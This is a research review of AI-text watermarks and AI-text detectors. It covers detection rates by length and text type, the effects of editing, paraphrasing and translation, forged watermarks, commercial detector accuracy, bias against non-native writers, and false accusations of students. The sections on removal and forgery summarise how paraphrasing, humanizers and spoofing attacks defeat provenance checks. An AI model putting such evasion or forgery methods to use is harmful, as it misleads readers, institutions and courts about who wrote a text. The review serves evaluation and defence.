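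Doubling the length also helped less than the square-root rule suggests. If every passage had the same entropy, going from 200 to 400 tokens should have raised detection from 39% to about 70%. The gain was probably smaller because passages vary in entropy. Extra length helps a free-flowing answer a lot but hardly helps one made up of facts and set phrases.

The green-list test caught 98.4% of passages at the same length with a much stricter threshold, so 39% isn't a limit on text watermarks in general. That test, however, used an older model and a watermark that changes the model's probabilities. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (Aremu, Poppi and Lukas, 2026) tested green-list watermarks on Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The detector caught 92.5% of unedited answers with a standard setting and 97.5% with settings tuned for different kinds of request,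 while wrongly flagging about 0.1% of unmarked text. These answers could be longer than the earlier passages, and the watermark used a stronger push of δ = 4 or more. About 98% of the answers stayed under the study's perplexity limit, but the researchers caution that this doesn't show the answers were correct.

Much of the difference therefore comes from leaving the model's probabilities unchanged. A provider could make short texts easier to detect by distorting those probabilities more, but companies have a commercial reason not to, because customers would notice worse writing much sooner than a better watermark.

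The detector matters as well. Nemecek and colleagues used the simple mean score, and a trained detector would probably have caught more. OpenAI's text watermark reportedly catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive rate, roughly twice the share Nemecek and colleagues found. Their results also don't show how Gemini or Claude performs, because they come from two fairly small open models answering English questions. A deployed system may use different settings and a better detector on a model with less entropy. These settings are mostly secret. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark using only prompts and responses, but the planned test was inconclusive.

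Anthropic warns that a very short passage may not carry a reliable signal, but it doesn't give a minimum length.

Delbianco and colleagues argue that people should not treat the code's 200-token threshold as a promise about detection. They simulated a one-round tournament watermark in text with one token in ten replaced, and allowed their detector to answer "inconclusive". At 200 tokens, the detector confirmed the watermark in 24% of marked documents and was inconclusive on two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it confirmed the watermark in 90%. The simulation is much simpler than a real system, but the paper is right to distinguish the length at which a provider has to start marking from the length at which a court or a newspaper could rely on the result, which is probably several times greater. A review, an email or a social media post will often be shorter than that.

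### Code

Code is the hardest common kind of text to watermark because so much of it is fixed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the example of a standard loop that adds up a list of numbers. After the first few characters, a programmer and a language model would type nearly the same thing, so nobody could tell who wrote it, and changing a token might break the program. Anthropic says that its watermark does not apply where an exact output is required, and that code generally contains less of it than other text. Comments in the code leave more room for a watermark.

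Nemecek and colleagues tested watermarking on 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each, and compared detection on code and prose. Their measure can be read as the chance that a marked sample scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Prose scored 0.78 on Gemma and 0.82 on Llama, while code scored 0.55 and 0.57. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

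Watermarking did little harm to the programs. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked samples passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unmarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% passed with the watermark and 63.8% without it, a small but statistically significant loss, though the margin of error included a loss of slightly more than five points. When Claude's watermark was announced, many users objected that it would ruin generated code. These results suggest that the complaint was mostly misplaced, at least for this method, and that the larger problem is that the watermark can hardly be detected.

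One remedy is to ignore the tokens that offer no choice. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) adapts the green list to mark and test only tokens whose entropy is above a threshold. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, of which 160 are forced and 40 are free, and the watermark makes 32 of the free ones green. About 80 of the forced tokens will be green by chance, so testing all 200 gives 112 green tokens and a z of only 1.7. Testing only the 40 free tokens gives a z of 3.8. Research that Nemecek and colleagues review found that leaving the forced tokens unmarked also largely restored the correctness that programs lost when every token carried a green-list watermark.

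The drawback is that the detector can't tell from the text alone which tokens were free. It needs a language model to estimate this, which makes detection slower and more computationally intensive. A ten-line function may also have too few free tokens for reliable detection, even if the detector identifies them all correctly. The Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty, so for now a weak watermark in code has little legal consequence in the EU.

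## What do editing, paraphrasing and forgery do to detection?

Light editing gradually weakens a watermark, even one that a detector easily finds in fresh output, and a complete rewrite by another language model usually removes it. People can also make a watermark appear in text that the model never wrote, by imitating the pattern or altering a marked passage. This kind of forgery is a more serious problem than removal for anyone who wants to use a watermark as evidence.

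### Ordinary edits

In SynthID-Text, a token's watermark score depends on the token itself and on the four before it, which supply the seed. Replacing one token therefore scrambles its own score and the scores of the next four.

Delbianco and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose an editor who doesn't know the key replaces each token with probability δ, independently of the others, and each score depends on the h tokens before it. A score keeps its signal only if the editor has left all h + 1 tokens alone, so on average

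share of the signal that survives = (1 − δ)^(h+1)

The damaged scores stay in the text as noise, and the detector can't tell them from the intact ones. The average signal therefore shrinks to this share, and the amount of text the detector needs grows with the inverse square of the share. For h = 4, as in SynthID-Text:

| Tokens replaced | Signal that survives | Text needed, compared with unedited text |
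|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 59% | 2.9 times |
| 20% | 33% | 9 times |
| 30% | 17% | 35 times |

An unedited passage made entirely of 60/40 choices needs about 270 tokens for detection. It would need about 780 if 10% of the tokens were replaced, and about 2,500 if 20% were.

In the paper's simulation, a 4,000-token document could tolerate replacement of only 20% of its tokens. Wrongly assuming that the intact scores still count in full gives a limit of 36%. A provider that made this mistake when testing its watermark for the EU's code would claim nearly twice the robustness it had.

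In the simulation, detection withstood more editing in longer documents, but only up to a point. At 1,600 tokens, the detector confirmed 88% of unedited marked documents and 3% of those with 40% of their tokens replaced. As a cautious detector should, it returned "inconclusive" for most of the others instead of a wrong answer.

That caution depends on calibrating the detector on edited text. When Delbianco and colleagues set thresholds on clean output and then tested documents with 15% of tokens replaced, the detector wrongly returned "not supported" for at least 80% of the marked documents, compared with an intended rate of 10%. A provider that calibrates on fresh output and then checks text found online could make the same mistake.

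The formula covers only scattered replacements that leave the length unchanged, while people also insert, delete and reorder words. But they often rewrite one sentence and leave the next three alone, and clustered changes like these damage fewer scores than the same number of scattered ones.

In experiments, strong watermarks survived light editing fairly well. *VOW* (2026) tested several text watermarks after software had replaced 30% of eligible words, such as nouns and verbs, with synonyms. With enough text, most detectors still caught more than 85% of marked passages at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. The paper's own watermark looks back two tokens. A version that looked back one token survived editing better, and a version that looked back four did worse, as the formula predicts.

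However, short windows make forgery easier. Nemecek and colleagues note that a green list that never changes withstands editing better but is easier to reverse-engineer.

There is less evidence about commercial watermarks. OpenAI's detection rate reportedly drops to 17% after 25% of the words change. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite. Nemecek and colleagues find this consistent with research on the published method, but outsiders can't test the deployed system.

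### Early paraphrase experiments

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text but changes most of the short runs of tokens that carry the watermark. If the paraphrasing model uses the same watermark, its output will be marked too, but other models don't use the original key.

The best-known experiments date from 2023, and the models in them are long out of date. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and ran 300-token answers from GPT-2 through it once. They set every detector to flag 1% of human-written text. The table shows the results at the heaviest setting, which changed both the wording and the order of the content.

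| Detector | Original text caught | Paraphrased text caught |
|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 56% |
| DetectGPT, which tests how predictable the wording is | 75% | 8% |
| OpenAI's classifier, since withdrawn | 59% | 33% |
| Search of the provider's stored output | 100% | 98% |

The watermark was more robust than the two detectors that judge style and statistics. On Wikipedia-style text, paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% and the watermark's from 100% to 57.2%.

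The stored-output method, called *retrieval*, is a form of logging that looks for similar content instead of exact wording. With 15 million stored texts, it caught 97% of paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80% in one based on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figure was 90% with one million stored texts, so accuracy fell as the archive grew, and popular chatbots now produce far more than 15 million answers. Retrieval also worked badly on very short passages, catching under 25% of paraphrases 20 tokens long. It can't cover models that people run on their own computers.

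*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that repeated paraphrasing lowers detection rates much more. On 300-token news passages, it cut the detection rate for a green-list watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%, with 1% false positives. The rate was already below 50% after two rounds. Retrieval caught almost all the passages after one round but less than about 60% after five. The detection rate of one of OpenAI's trained detectors fell from 100% to 60%.

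Human judges gave 89% of the DIPPER paraphrases high marks for grammar and quality but only 70% high marks for preserving the content. A spammer might accept changes to the content that a journalist wouldn't.

### What newer models do to newer watermarks

Current language models paraphrase well enough that one rewrite usually removes a text watermark. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark by Liang and colleagues that compared ten watermarks. Moderate paraphrasing cut detection of SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 49.8%, and a single paraphrase by ChatGPT cut detection of every watermark to below 30%.

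*VOW* repeated its test with paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. None of the watermarks remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing by either model, and the paper's own scheme detected fewer than 10% of marked passages.

Making the watermark stronger helps only a little. Aremu and colleagues searched for green-list settings that would favour robustness over quality on requests prone to misuse. Their best settings wrongly flagged about 0.1% of unmarked text and caught 17% of these answers after DIPPER paraphrased them, compared with 3% for a standard setting and a target of 50%.

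Watermarks appear to do even worse in Tamim and Khan's own experiment. After a small model paraphrased the texts, the detectors missed the watermark in every run that started from a detected green-list text, and in 58 of 59 runs for SynthID-Text. But the detectors had found the watermark in only 20 of the 90 original texts, so these failure rates depend on many rewrites of a few passages and are weaker evidence than they first appear. The low initial detection rate also suggests that the settings or the detectors were weak even before paraphrasing.

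*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports better results for a model trained to add a watermark when its prompt tells it to. Three rounds of paraphrasing lowered AUC, the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, from at least 0.99 to between 0.80 and 0.87, depending on the watermark.

A detector with an AUC of 0.85 can still miss most marked texts when few false positives are allowed. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 19% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate. The newer scheme probably withstands paraphrase better than most, but this result doesn't show that a school or a court could rely on it.

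Translation varies more in its effect. In the same paper, AUC stayed between 0.93 and 0.98 after marked text was translated into French and back, perhaps because much of the wording survived. Summarising a text and then expanding it lowered AUC further, to 0.60 for one watermark and 0.89 for another. *Cross-Lingual Summarization as a Black-Box Watermark Removal Attack* (2025) found that detection collapsed at a 1% false-positive rate when the rewriting combined summary with a change of language. People do all of these things for ordinary reasons, and a student who reads an English answer and summarises it in Spanish may remove the watermark without knowing it was there.

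Removing a watermark doesn't require much expertise either. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on six kinds of watermark. A specialised attack removed the most watermarks, but general rewriting by a language model did best when the output also had to pass an automatic quality check.

### Why a determined attacker can win

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether a better design could solve the problem. They call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without substantially lowering the quality of the output. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

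1. The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is as good as the original.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to the whole range of other good answers.

The proof starts from the fact that most requests have a huge number of good answers, and a detector that rarely raises false alarms must leave nearly all of them unflagged. The attacker takes a watermarked answer and makes one small change after another, rejecting any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the final text no longer depends on the original, so it is no more likely to trigger the detector than a good answer written without the watermark key. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would escape detection about 99% of the time.

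Keeping the key secret doesn't help, since the attacker never uses it. The attacker also doesn't need to preserve the meaning. For a student who wants a good grade, a different essay of the same quality is as useful as a paraphrase.

Some answers, such as the solution to an equation, have no good alternatives, so small changes would always spoil them. But a watermark also needs alternatives, so these answers can't carry one.

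Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks in a version of Meta's Llama 2. For the green-list method, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, well below any sensible detection threshold. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) challenged both assumptions. The researchers used software to change marked texts up to 1,000 times, then tested whether other models could identify which of two starting texts each result came from. The models were always right, so the texts still carried traces of their origin, which the proof requires them to lose. Automated judges of quality were also unreliable, and the best scored 77% on a measure of agreement with human judgments. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but this fell to about 10% after people checked that the quality was intact.

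This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but ordinary paraphrasing can still defeat watermarks. The low success rate applies to repeated changes guided by an imperfect judge. A capable model can rewrite the whole passage at once, and the 2026 experiments found that one rewrite was often enough. Zhang and colleagues also expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since either paper appeared.

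Watermarks can still be useful despite the theorem, which concerns an attacker willing to make an effort. Much AI-generated text reaches readers with few or no changes. Zhang and colleagues say that *weak* watermarks, which withstand only specified changes, can help keep AI text out of training data, trace an exact passage to its source, and make cheating or misinformation harder.

A determined attacker can also use a model that never adds a watermark, which is easier than removing one. A stronger watermark on Claude or Gemini would therefore do little against a well-organised propaganda campaign, though it would do more to catch a careless user who pastes an answer directly into a review site.

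### Forged watermarks

Forgery, or *spoofing*, makes a watermark appear on text that the model did not write. A forger can learn part of the hidden pattern from a large sample of watermarked output. Sadasivan and colleagues did this with a green-list watermark and built a tool that helped people write text the detector accepted as watermarked. The detector's AUC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, meaning that forged texts nearly always scored higher than genuinely watermarked ones.

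More recent attacks don't require a person to write the words. In tests by Li and colleagues, one method produced text that a green-list detector accepted as watermarked 98% to 100% of the time. When the text also had to pass a quality check, the success rate fell to between 47% and 64%, which is still high enough to undermine the watermark as proof of origin.

A second kind of forgery starts with text the model did write. Suppose a chatbot gives a 300-token answer warning readers not to combine two medicines, and someone deletes the word "not". The deletion affects about four of the 300 token scores, so the detector still attributes the dangerous advice to the chatbot. The attack works because a watermark robust enough to survive harmless edits also survives edits that reverse the meaning. *DualGuard* (2025) calls this piggyback spoofing and proposes a watermark that can detect the tampering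 and trace its source.

Retrieval detectors, which compare text with a provider's stored output, have a similar weakness. If a user asks a model to reword an essay, the provider's archive will contain a close match for an essay the model didn't write. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a teacher could use this to frame an innocent student. In their tests, their forgeries fooled the retrieval detector every time.

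Forgery matters more than removal when someone uses a watermark as evidence. After removal, the detector finds nothing, but a negative result was weak evidence anyway. Forgery undermines the positive result, which is the one people would act on. A detector's false-positive rate covers accidental matches but not deliberate fakes, and people with a reason to fake a watermark are most likely to appear in the disputes that reach a court.

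Tamim and Khan add that a positive result may have an innocent cause other than chance. A model trained on another model's watermarked output can inherit traces of the watermark, so the text may come from a different company's system. They assessed their three watermarks against the five factors that US federal courts consider for scientific evidence, which include a known error rate and accepted standards, and none met more than two. Their settings were poor, so a well-run commercial detector might have better error rates, but it would still need to account for forgery.

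Opening a detector to the public makes forgery easier. *VOW* tested detectors that let a user work out whether each word choice matches the key. With that information, all 1,000 forgeries passed for two watermarks and 902 of 1,000 passed for a third. The forged text was only slightly less fluent than ordinary marked text. A detector that gives only an overall verdict reveals less. The risk of forgery is a better reason than detection errors to restrict access to text detectors, as the EU's code allows.

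Aremu and colleagues describe one partial defence, in which the provider switches at random between several secret keys and accepts a text only if exactly one of them matches. A forger who can't separate the samples by key tends to copy a mixture of patterns. Under the method's assumptions, a forgery succeeds at most half the time with two keys, and at most about 42% of the time with four. A success rate of half is far too high for a court, but the method would make large-scale forgery less dependable.

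A cryptographic signature hidden in the words would be much harder to fake. *VOW* tested one such scheme and found that it needed long texts and made the prose far less fluent. The scheme also failed after synonym replacement, because a signature certifies one exact wording. Watermark designers therefore have to choose how much forgery they will tolerate in return for a watermark that survives copy-editing.

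### Are image watermarks any safer?

Attackers can remove image watermarks too. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also covers images, because small changes to a few pixels rarely spoil a picture. Their method removed two watermarks for AI-generated images with only minor loss of quality. The University of Maryland researchers whom TechNet cited to California's legislators had already done much the same.

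The difference comes more from ordinary users' edits. People crop, compress and screenshot pictures, and engineers can design an image watermark to survive those changes because a picture has much more room for it than text does. People reword, shorten and translate text, and each of these edits replaces the tokens that hold the watermark.

Content Credentials also give pictures some protection against forgery. Someone who plants a fake watermark in a photograph still can't produce a valid credential from the company they want to blame. A valid credential is good evidence of who signed the picture, though a missing one proves little. A pasted paragraph has no credential attached, so the watermark is the only evidence of where it came from.

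This makes a lighter marking duty for text easier to defend than the claim that watermarks work for images and fail for text. Neither kind of watermark is safe against a determined attacker. The advantage of image watermarks in everyday use may also shrink as more people edit their pictures with AI tools, which can redraw a whole image much as a chatbot rewrites a paragraph.

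## How reliable are detectors that work without a watermark?

When a text has no watermark, an outside reader can judge only its wording. Post-hoc detectors automate that judgment. The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text that a person wrote without help. In a test published in October 2026, Pangram, one of these detectors, wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 scientific abstracts. But the same version of Pangram missed 80% of the abstracts that one new AI model had rewritten. Detectors also often flag human writing that AI has polished.

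### Predictability tests and trained classifiers

Language models favour likely words, so their text is usually more predictable to another language model than human writing is. A predictability test runs the text through a model and records the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The simplest test, described in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), averages the logarithms of the probabilities and treats a high average as a sign of AI. Other tests also measure "burstiness", which is how much predictability varies across the text, or compare the predictions of two models.

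Predictability tests need no training examples, but people can write predictable prose too. Anyone who has read a tenancy agreement has seen some.

A trained classifier is a neural network that learns from many texts labelled as written by humans or by AI. It can use any difference between the two groups, and often nobody can say which differences it uses. Pangram's developers pair each human text with a closely matched AI text, so that the classifier can't simply learn that, for example, people write about football and AI writes about productivity. They also retrain it repeatedly on difficult cases to reduce false positives.

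Outsiders don't always agree on which kind of detector a commercial product is. The paper on peer reviews describes GPTZero as a trained classifier, while the research group Epoch AI says it relies on perplexity and burstiness.

### The failures of 2023

OpenAI launched a free classifier on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, and withdrew it on 20 July because of low accuracy. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) reported that the tool caught 26% of AI-written texts in a test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If half the texts checked were AI-written, about one in four flagged texts would have been human-written. OpenAI had already raised the threshold to limit false positives. It also warned that the tool was very unreliable below 1,000 characters (perhaps 170 English words) and worked much worse in other languages.

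*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

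The researchers suspected that the detectors were flagging essays for their limited vocabulary, which lowers perplexity. When they had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average false-positive rate fell to 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

The researchers changed only the wording of each essay, so the result is good evidence that word choice caused many of the errors. It is weaker evidence about detectors in general, because the samples were small and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

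### Commercial detectors on unedited text

Two independent evaluations cover the same three commercial detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI used 495 passages of about 500 words from 99 established authors. It had three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write 297 passages from a simple prompt and another 297, each in the style of one of those authors. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 for the first evaluation and each detector's own verdict for the second.

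| Detector | Human text flagged, 2025 | AI text missed, 2025 (by model) | Human text flagged, 2026 | Simple AI text missed, 2026 | AI imitations missed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 18% |

These results are far better than those of 2023. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports similar results from a smaller check, in which Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts and caught every text from three recent models. Older free tools have not improved in the same way. One, a classifier trained on GPT-2 output, flagged 95% of the human passages in the 2025 evaluation.

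A detector that flags none of 495 human-written passages could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.6%, or one text in 170. Epoch AI's human passages also came from well-known writers, whose prose may be easier to recognise as human than a student's.

Text length still affects reliability, though less than it did for OpenAI's classifier. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false-positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, depending on the type of text. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these passages.

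Style and subject have a greater effect on reliability. In Epoch AI's test, the detectors missed 24% to 29% of the AI imitations of scientific writing but at most 5% of the imitations of fiction.

Detectors also disagree about text whose origin nobody has verified. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. The two products disagreed on 118 of the 1,000 articles, and Pangram alone had labelled 108 of those AI-generated. The paper isn't independent of Pangram, since two of its authors also wrote Pangram's technical report. It also can't show which product was right.

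### What the companies say about themselves

Pangram claims much lower error rates than independent tests have been able to confirm so far. Its *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* puts the detector's false-positive rate on academic essays at 0.004%, or one in 25,000. The largest independent sample cited here had one error in 5,000 abstracts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 200,000 to one in 900.

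The biggest gap in the evidence concerns Turnitin, whose software many universities use. According to Pangram, Turnitin reports a false-positive rate of 0.51% for whole documents, or about one in 200. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin has given a rate of 4% for single sentences and declined to make its service available for testing. None of the independent evaluations above covers Turnitin, so its accuracy figures come only from the company.

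### What happens when a new model arrives?

Developers can train a classifier only on text from models that already exist. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured what happens as newer models appear. They took 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and used 23 models to reduce each one to its key points and write a new abstract from them. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and were released between June 2023 and August 2026. Nakajima and Mizuno then trained their own classifiers, with thresholds that flagged 1% of human abstracts.

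Classifiers trained on the model they were checking caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Classifiers trained only on a company's earlier models caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models with predecessors, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. A classifier trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward.

Detection collapsed where a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. This suggests that a classifier partly learns the words that particular models use most, rather than a lasting quality of machine prose. It also explains why classifiers trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught almost none of the rewrites by the older GPT-4.

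Keeping every model in the training data helps, but detectors can still flag human writing or miss AI text. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 separate classifiers and flagged an abstract if any classifier did, they wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts. One classifier trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram itself. The share of AI rewrites that it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. In Epoch AI's test, the same version (3.3.2) caught every passage written from a simple prompt. The two tests used different models and different tasks. Nakajima and Mizuno used short scientific abstracts that people had written and AI had then rewritten. Such rewrites are harder to detect, and they are closer to how many researchers use AI.

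Pangram retired that version on 30 September 2026, and its successor may do better on Muse-Glimmer, but the next unfamiliar model could cause the same problem.

### Text that a person wrote and AI polished

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither detector had flagged any of the 306 older originals.

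Karr and colleagues treat these flags as a danger to honest writers. Their experiment doesn't quite show that, because their prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, which goes well beyond correcting punctuation. The flags were correct in that a model had chosen many of the words. But a reader who takes "AI-generated" to mean that the author contributed no ideas would be wrong about all of these abstracts.

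Pangram also flagged 15% of recent originals, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts but only 2% of chemistry ones. Karr and colleagues link higher scores to long words and academic vocabulary. But the detectors flagged no originals from before ChatGPT in any of the four subjects, so much of the difference probably comes from theologians using AI more, or at least more visibly.

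People who try to hide AI use have a better chance of avoiding detection. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI rewrites through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that alters text to evade detectors, both products flagged fewer than 4% of them. Not every humanizer is this effective. When Jabarian and Imas used a different one a year earlier, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most types of text.

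### Does the bias against non-native writers persist?

Bias against non-native English speakers persists in some free detectors, but independent tests of the leading commercial ones have not found it. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers that an editing company had received between 2018 and 2022. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four simple predictability tests flagged nearly every manuscript, while Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two models, flagged almost none. The main problem therefore seems to be crude methods and badly chosen thresholds, not predictability tests in general.

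The manuscripts had no counterparts by native speakers, so these rates don't measure bias directly. But Park and colleagues compared each manuscript with the version a human editor had corrected. The corrections raised the false-positive rate of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32% and lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Authorship and content stayed the same, so the changes in the rates came from style.

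*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) has the best evidence on a commercial product. The researchers ran GPTZero, which gave them free access, on the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually none from the three admission rounds before ChatGPT could have had much influence, and they found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. They got similar overall results with Pangram.

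The original explanation may not hold outside English either. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the opposite of the English pattern.

Non-native writers can also be flagged more often because they use AI more. In the 2025 admission round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. If the flags are correct, the gap reflects a difference in AI use rather than false positives, and a rule against AI-polished prose affects people writing in a second language most.

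### Will detection become impossible?

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that even a perfect detector has a ceiling, which falls as AI writing becomes more like human writing. Imagine two enormous lists, one giving the probability that a person would write each possible text and the other the probability that a model would. The *total variation distance*, TV, measures how far the lists differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no text could come from both sources. The researchers proved that for any detector

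AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

AUC measures how well a detector separates AI texts from human ones, and a coin toss scores 0.5. A detector can exceed that score by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human text, minus half the square of that distance.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, the best possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector's true-positive rate also can't exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. So if TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that false-positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

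The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that AI and human writing are converging. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models come closer to human writing. They supported this with a toy simulation and a test of four sizes of GPT-2, in which the larger models had a smaller estimated total variation distance (TV) between their output and human writing. To make the estimate manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, which discards most of what makes writing recognisable.

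The second limit also implies that TV is at least a detector's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. The classifier that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on Muse-Glimmer alone caught 97.4% of that model's rewrites with about 1% false positives, so the TV between those rewrites and human abstracts was probably at least 0.96. Pangram missed most of the same rewrites because it had not learned how they differ from human abstracts. Current models writing in their default style seem to be far from the theoretical limit.

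The ceiling could still matter when someone trains or prompts a model to copy a particular writer, because a detector must then distinguish the model's text from that writer's prose. The misses in Epoch AI's imitation test may be an early sign of this.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the ceiling applies to a single observation. Suppose a weak test flags 55% of AI-written posts and 45% of human ones, so the TV between its verdicts on the two is only 0.1. On one post, the test is barely better than guessing. But if a social media account has 100 posts, all from the same kind of source, checking whether most are flagged gives the right answer about 84% of the time. With 1,000 posts, that rises to more than 99.9%. As with a watermark's signal, halving TV quadruples the number of posts needed.

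Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that the two results don't conflict. One describes how detection gets harder as human and AI text become more alike, and the other how much more text is then needed to compensate. The second result is most useful for detecting bots and fake reviewers, who produce many texts. It helps less with a student who hands in one essay, because the sentences are not independent samples, particularly if the student wrote half of them. More text can't make the best possible detector worse, but Schnell notes that it isn't guaranteed to reduce errors to zero.

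### Two detectors, two questions

A post-hoc detector estimates whether a text looks more like known AI writing than known human writing, while a watermark detector looks only for one provider's mark. Delbianco and colleagues stress that a watermark result, whether positive or negative, does not settle whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Text from another company's model will normally test negative, just as human text does.

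A watermark provider can largely calculate its detector's false-positive rate, which is how often unmarked text will match the watermark by chance. Developers of detectors that work without a watermark have to measure theirs on samples of human writing, and the result applies only to similar writing. Schnell argues that there is no single population of human prose, since lawyers, novelists and schoolchildren write differently.

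A score of "98% AI" is therefore easy to misread. According to Schnell, the number could be, for example, the share of sentences that resemble AI writing or a raw score rescaled to look like a percentage. Even a well-calibrated probability depends on how common AI-written text was in the developers' data, and that proportion may be quite different in a classroom.

Both kinds of detector struggle with paraphrased, short or highly predictable text. Both can also flag text that expresses a person's own ideas in a model's words. For example, Nemecek and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges human text that Claude has edited can carry Claude's watermark.

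Other weaknesses are mostly limited to one kind of detector. A new model's unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't affect a watermark detector that has the right key. Watermark detectors also avoid much of the bias against simple English, though Delbianco and colleagues caution that length, language and topic can still shift their scores. But only post-hoc detectors can assess text from models that add no watermark.

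## What happens when detector scores are used to accuse students?

Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by AI, and the university's detector flags 90% of the AI-written ones. If it also flags 1% of the 9,000 essays that students wrote themselves, 90 of the 990 flagged essays are the students' own work, or about 9%. If the false-positive rate is 5%, 450 of the 1,350 flagged essays are the students' own work, or a third.

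These shares also depend on how common AI-written essays are. The table keeps the same detector and changes only that.

| Essays written by AI | Wrong flags, at a 1% false-positive rate | Wrong flags, at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 52% | 85% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 33% |
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 5% |

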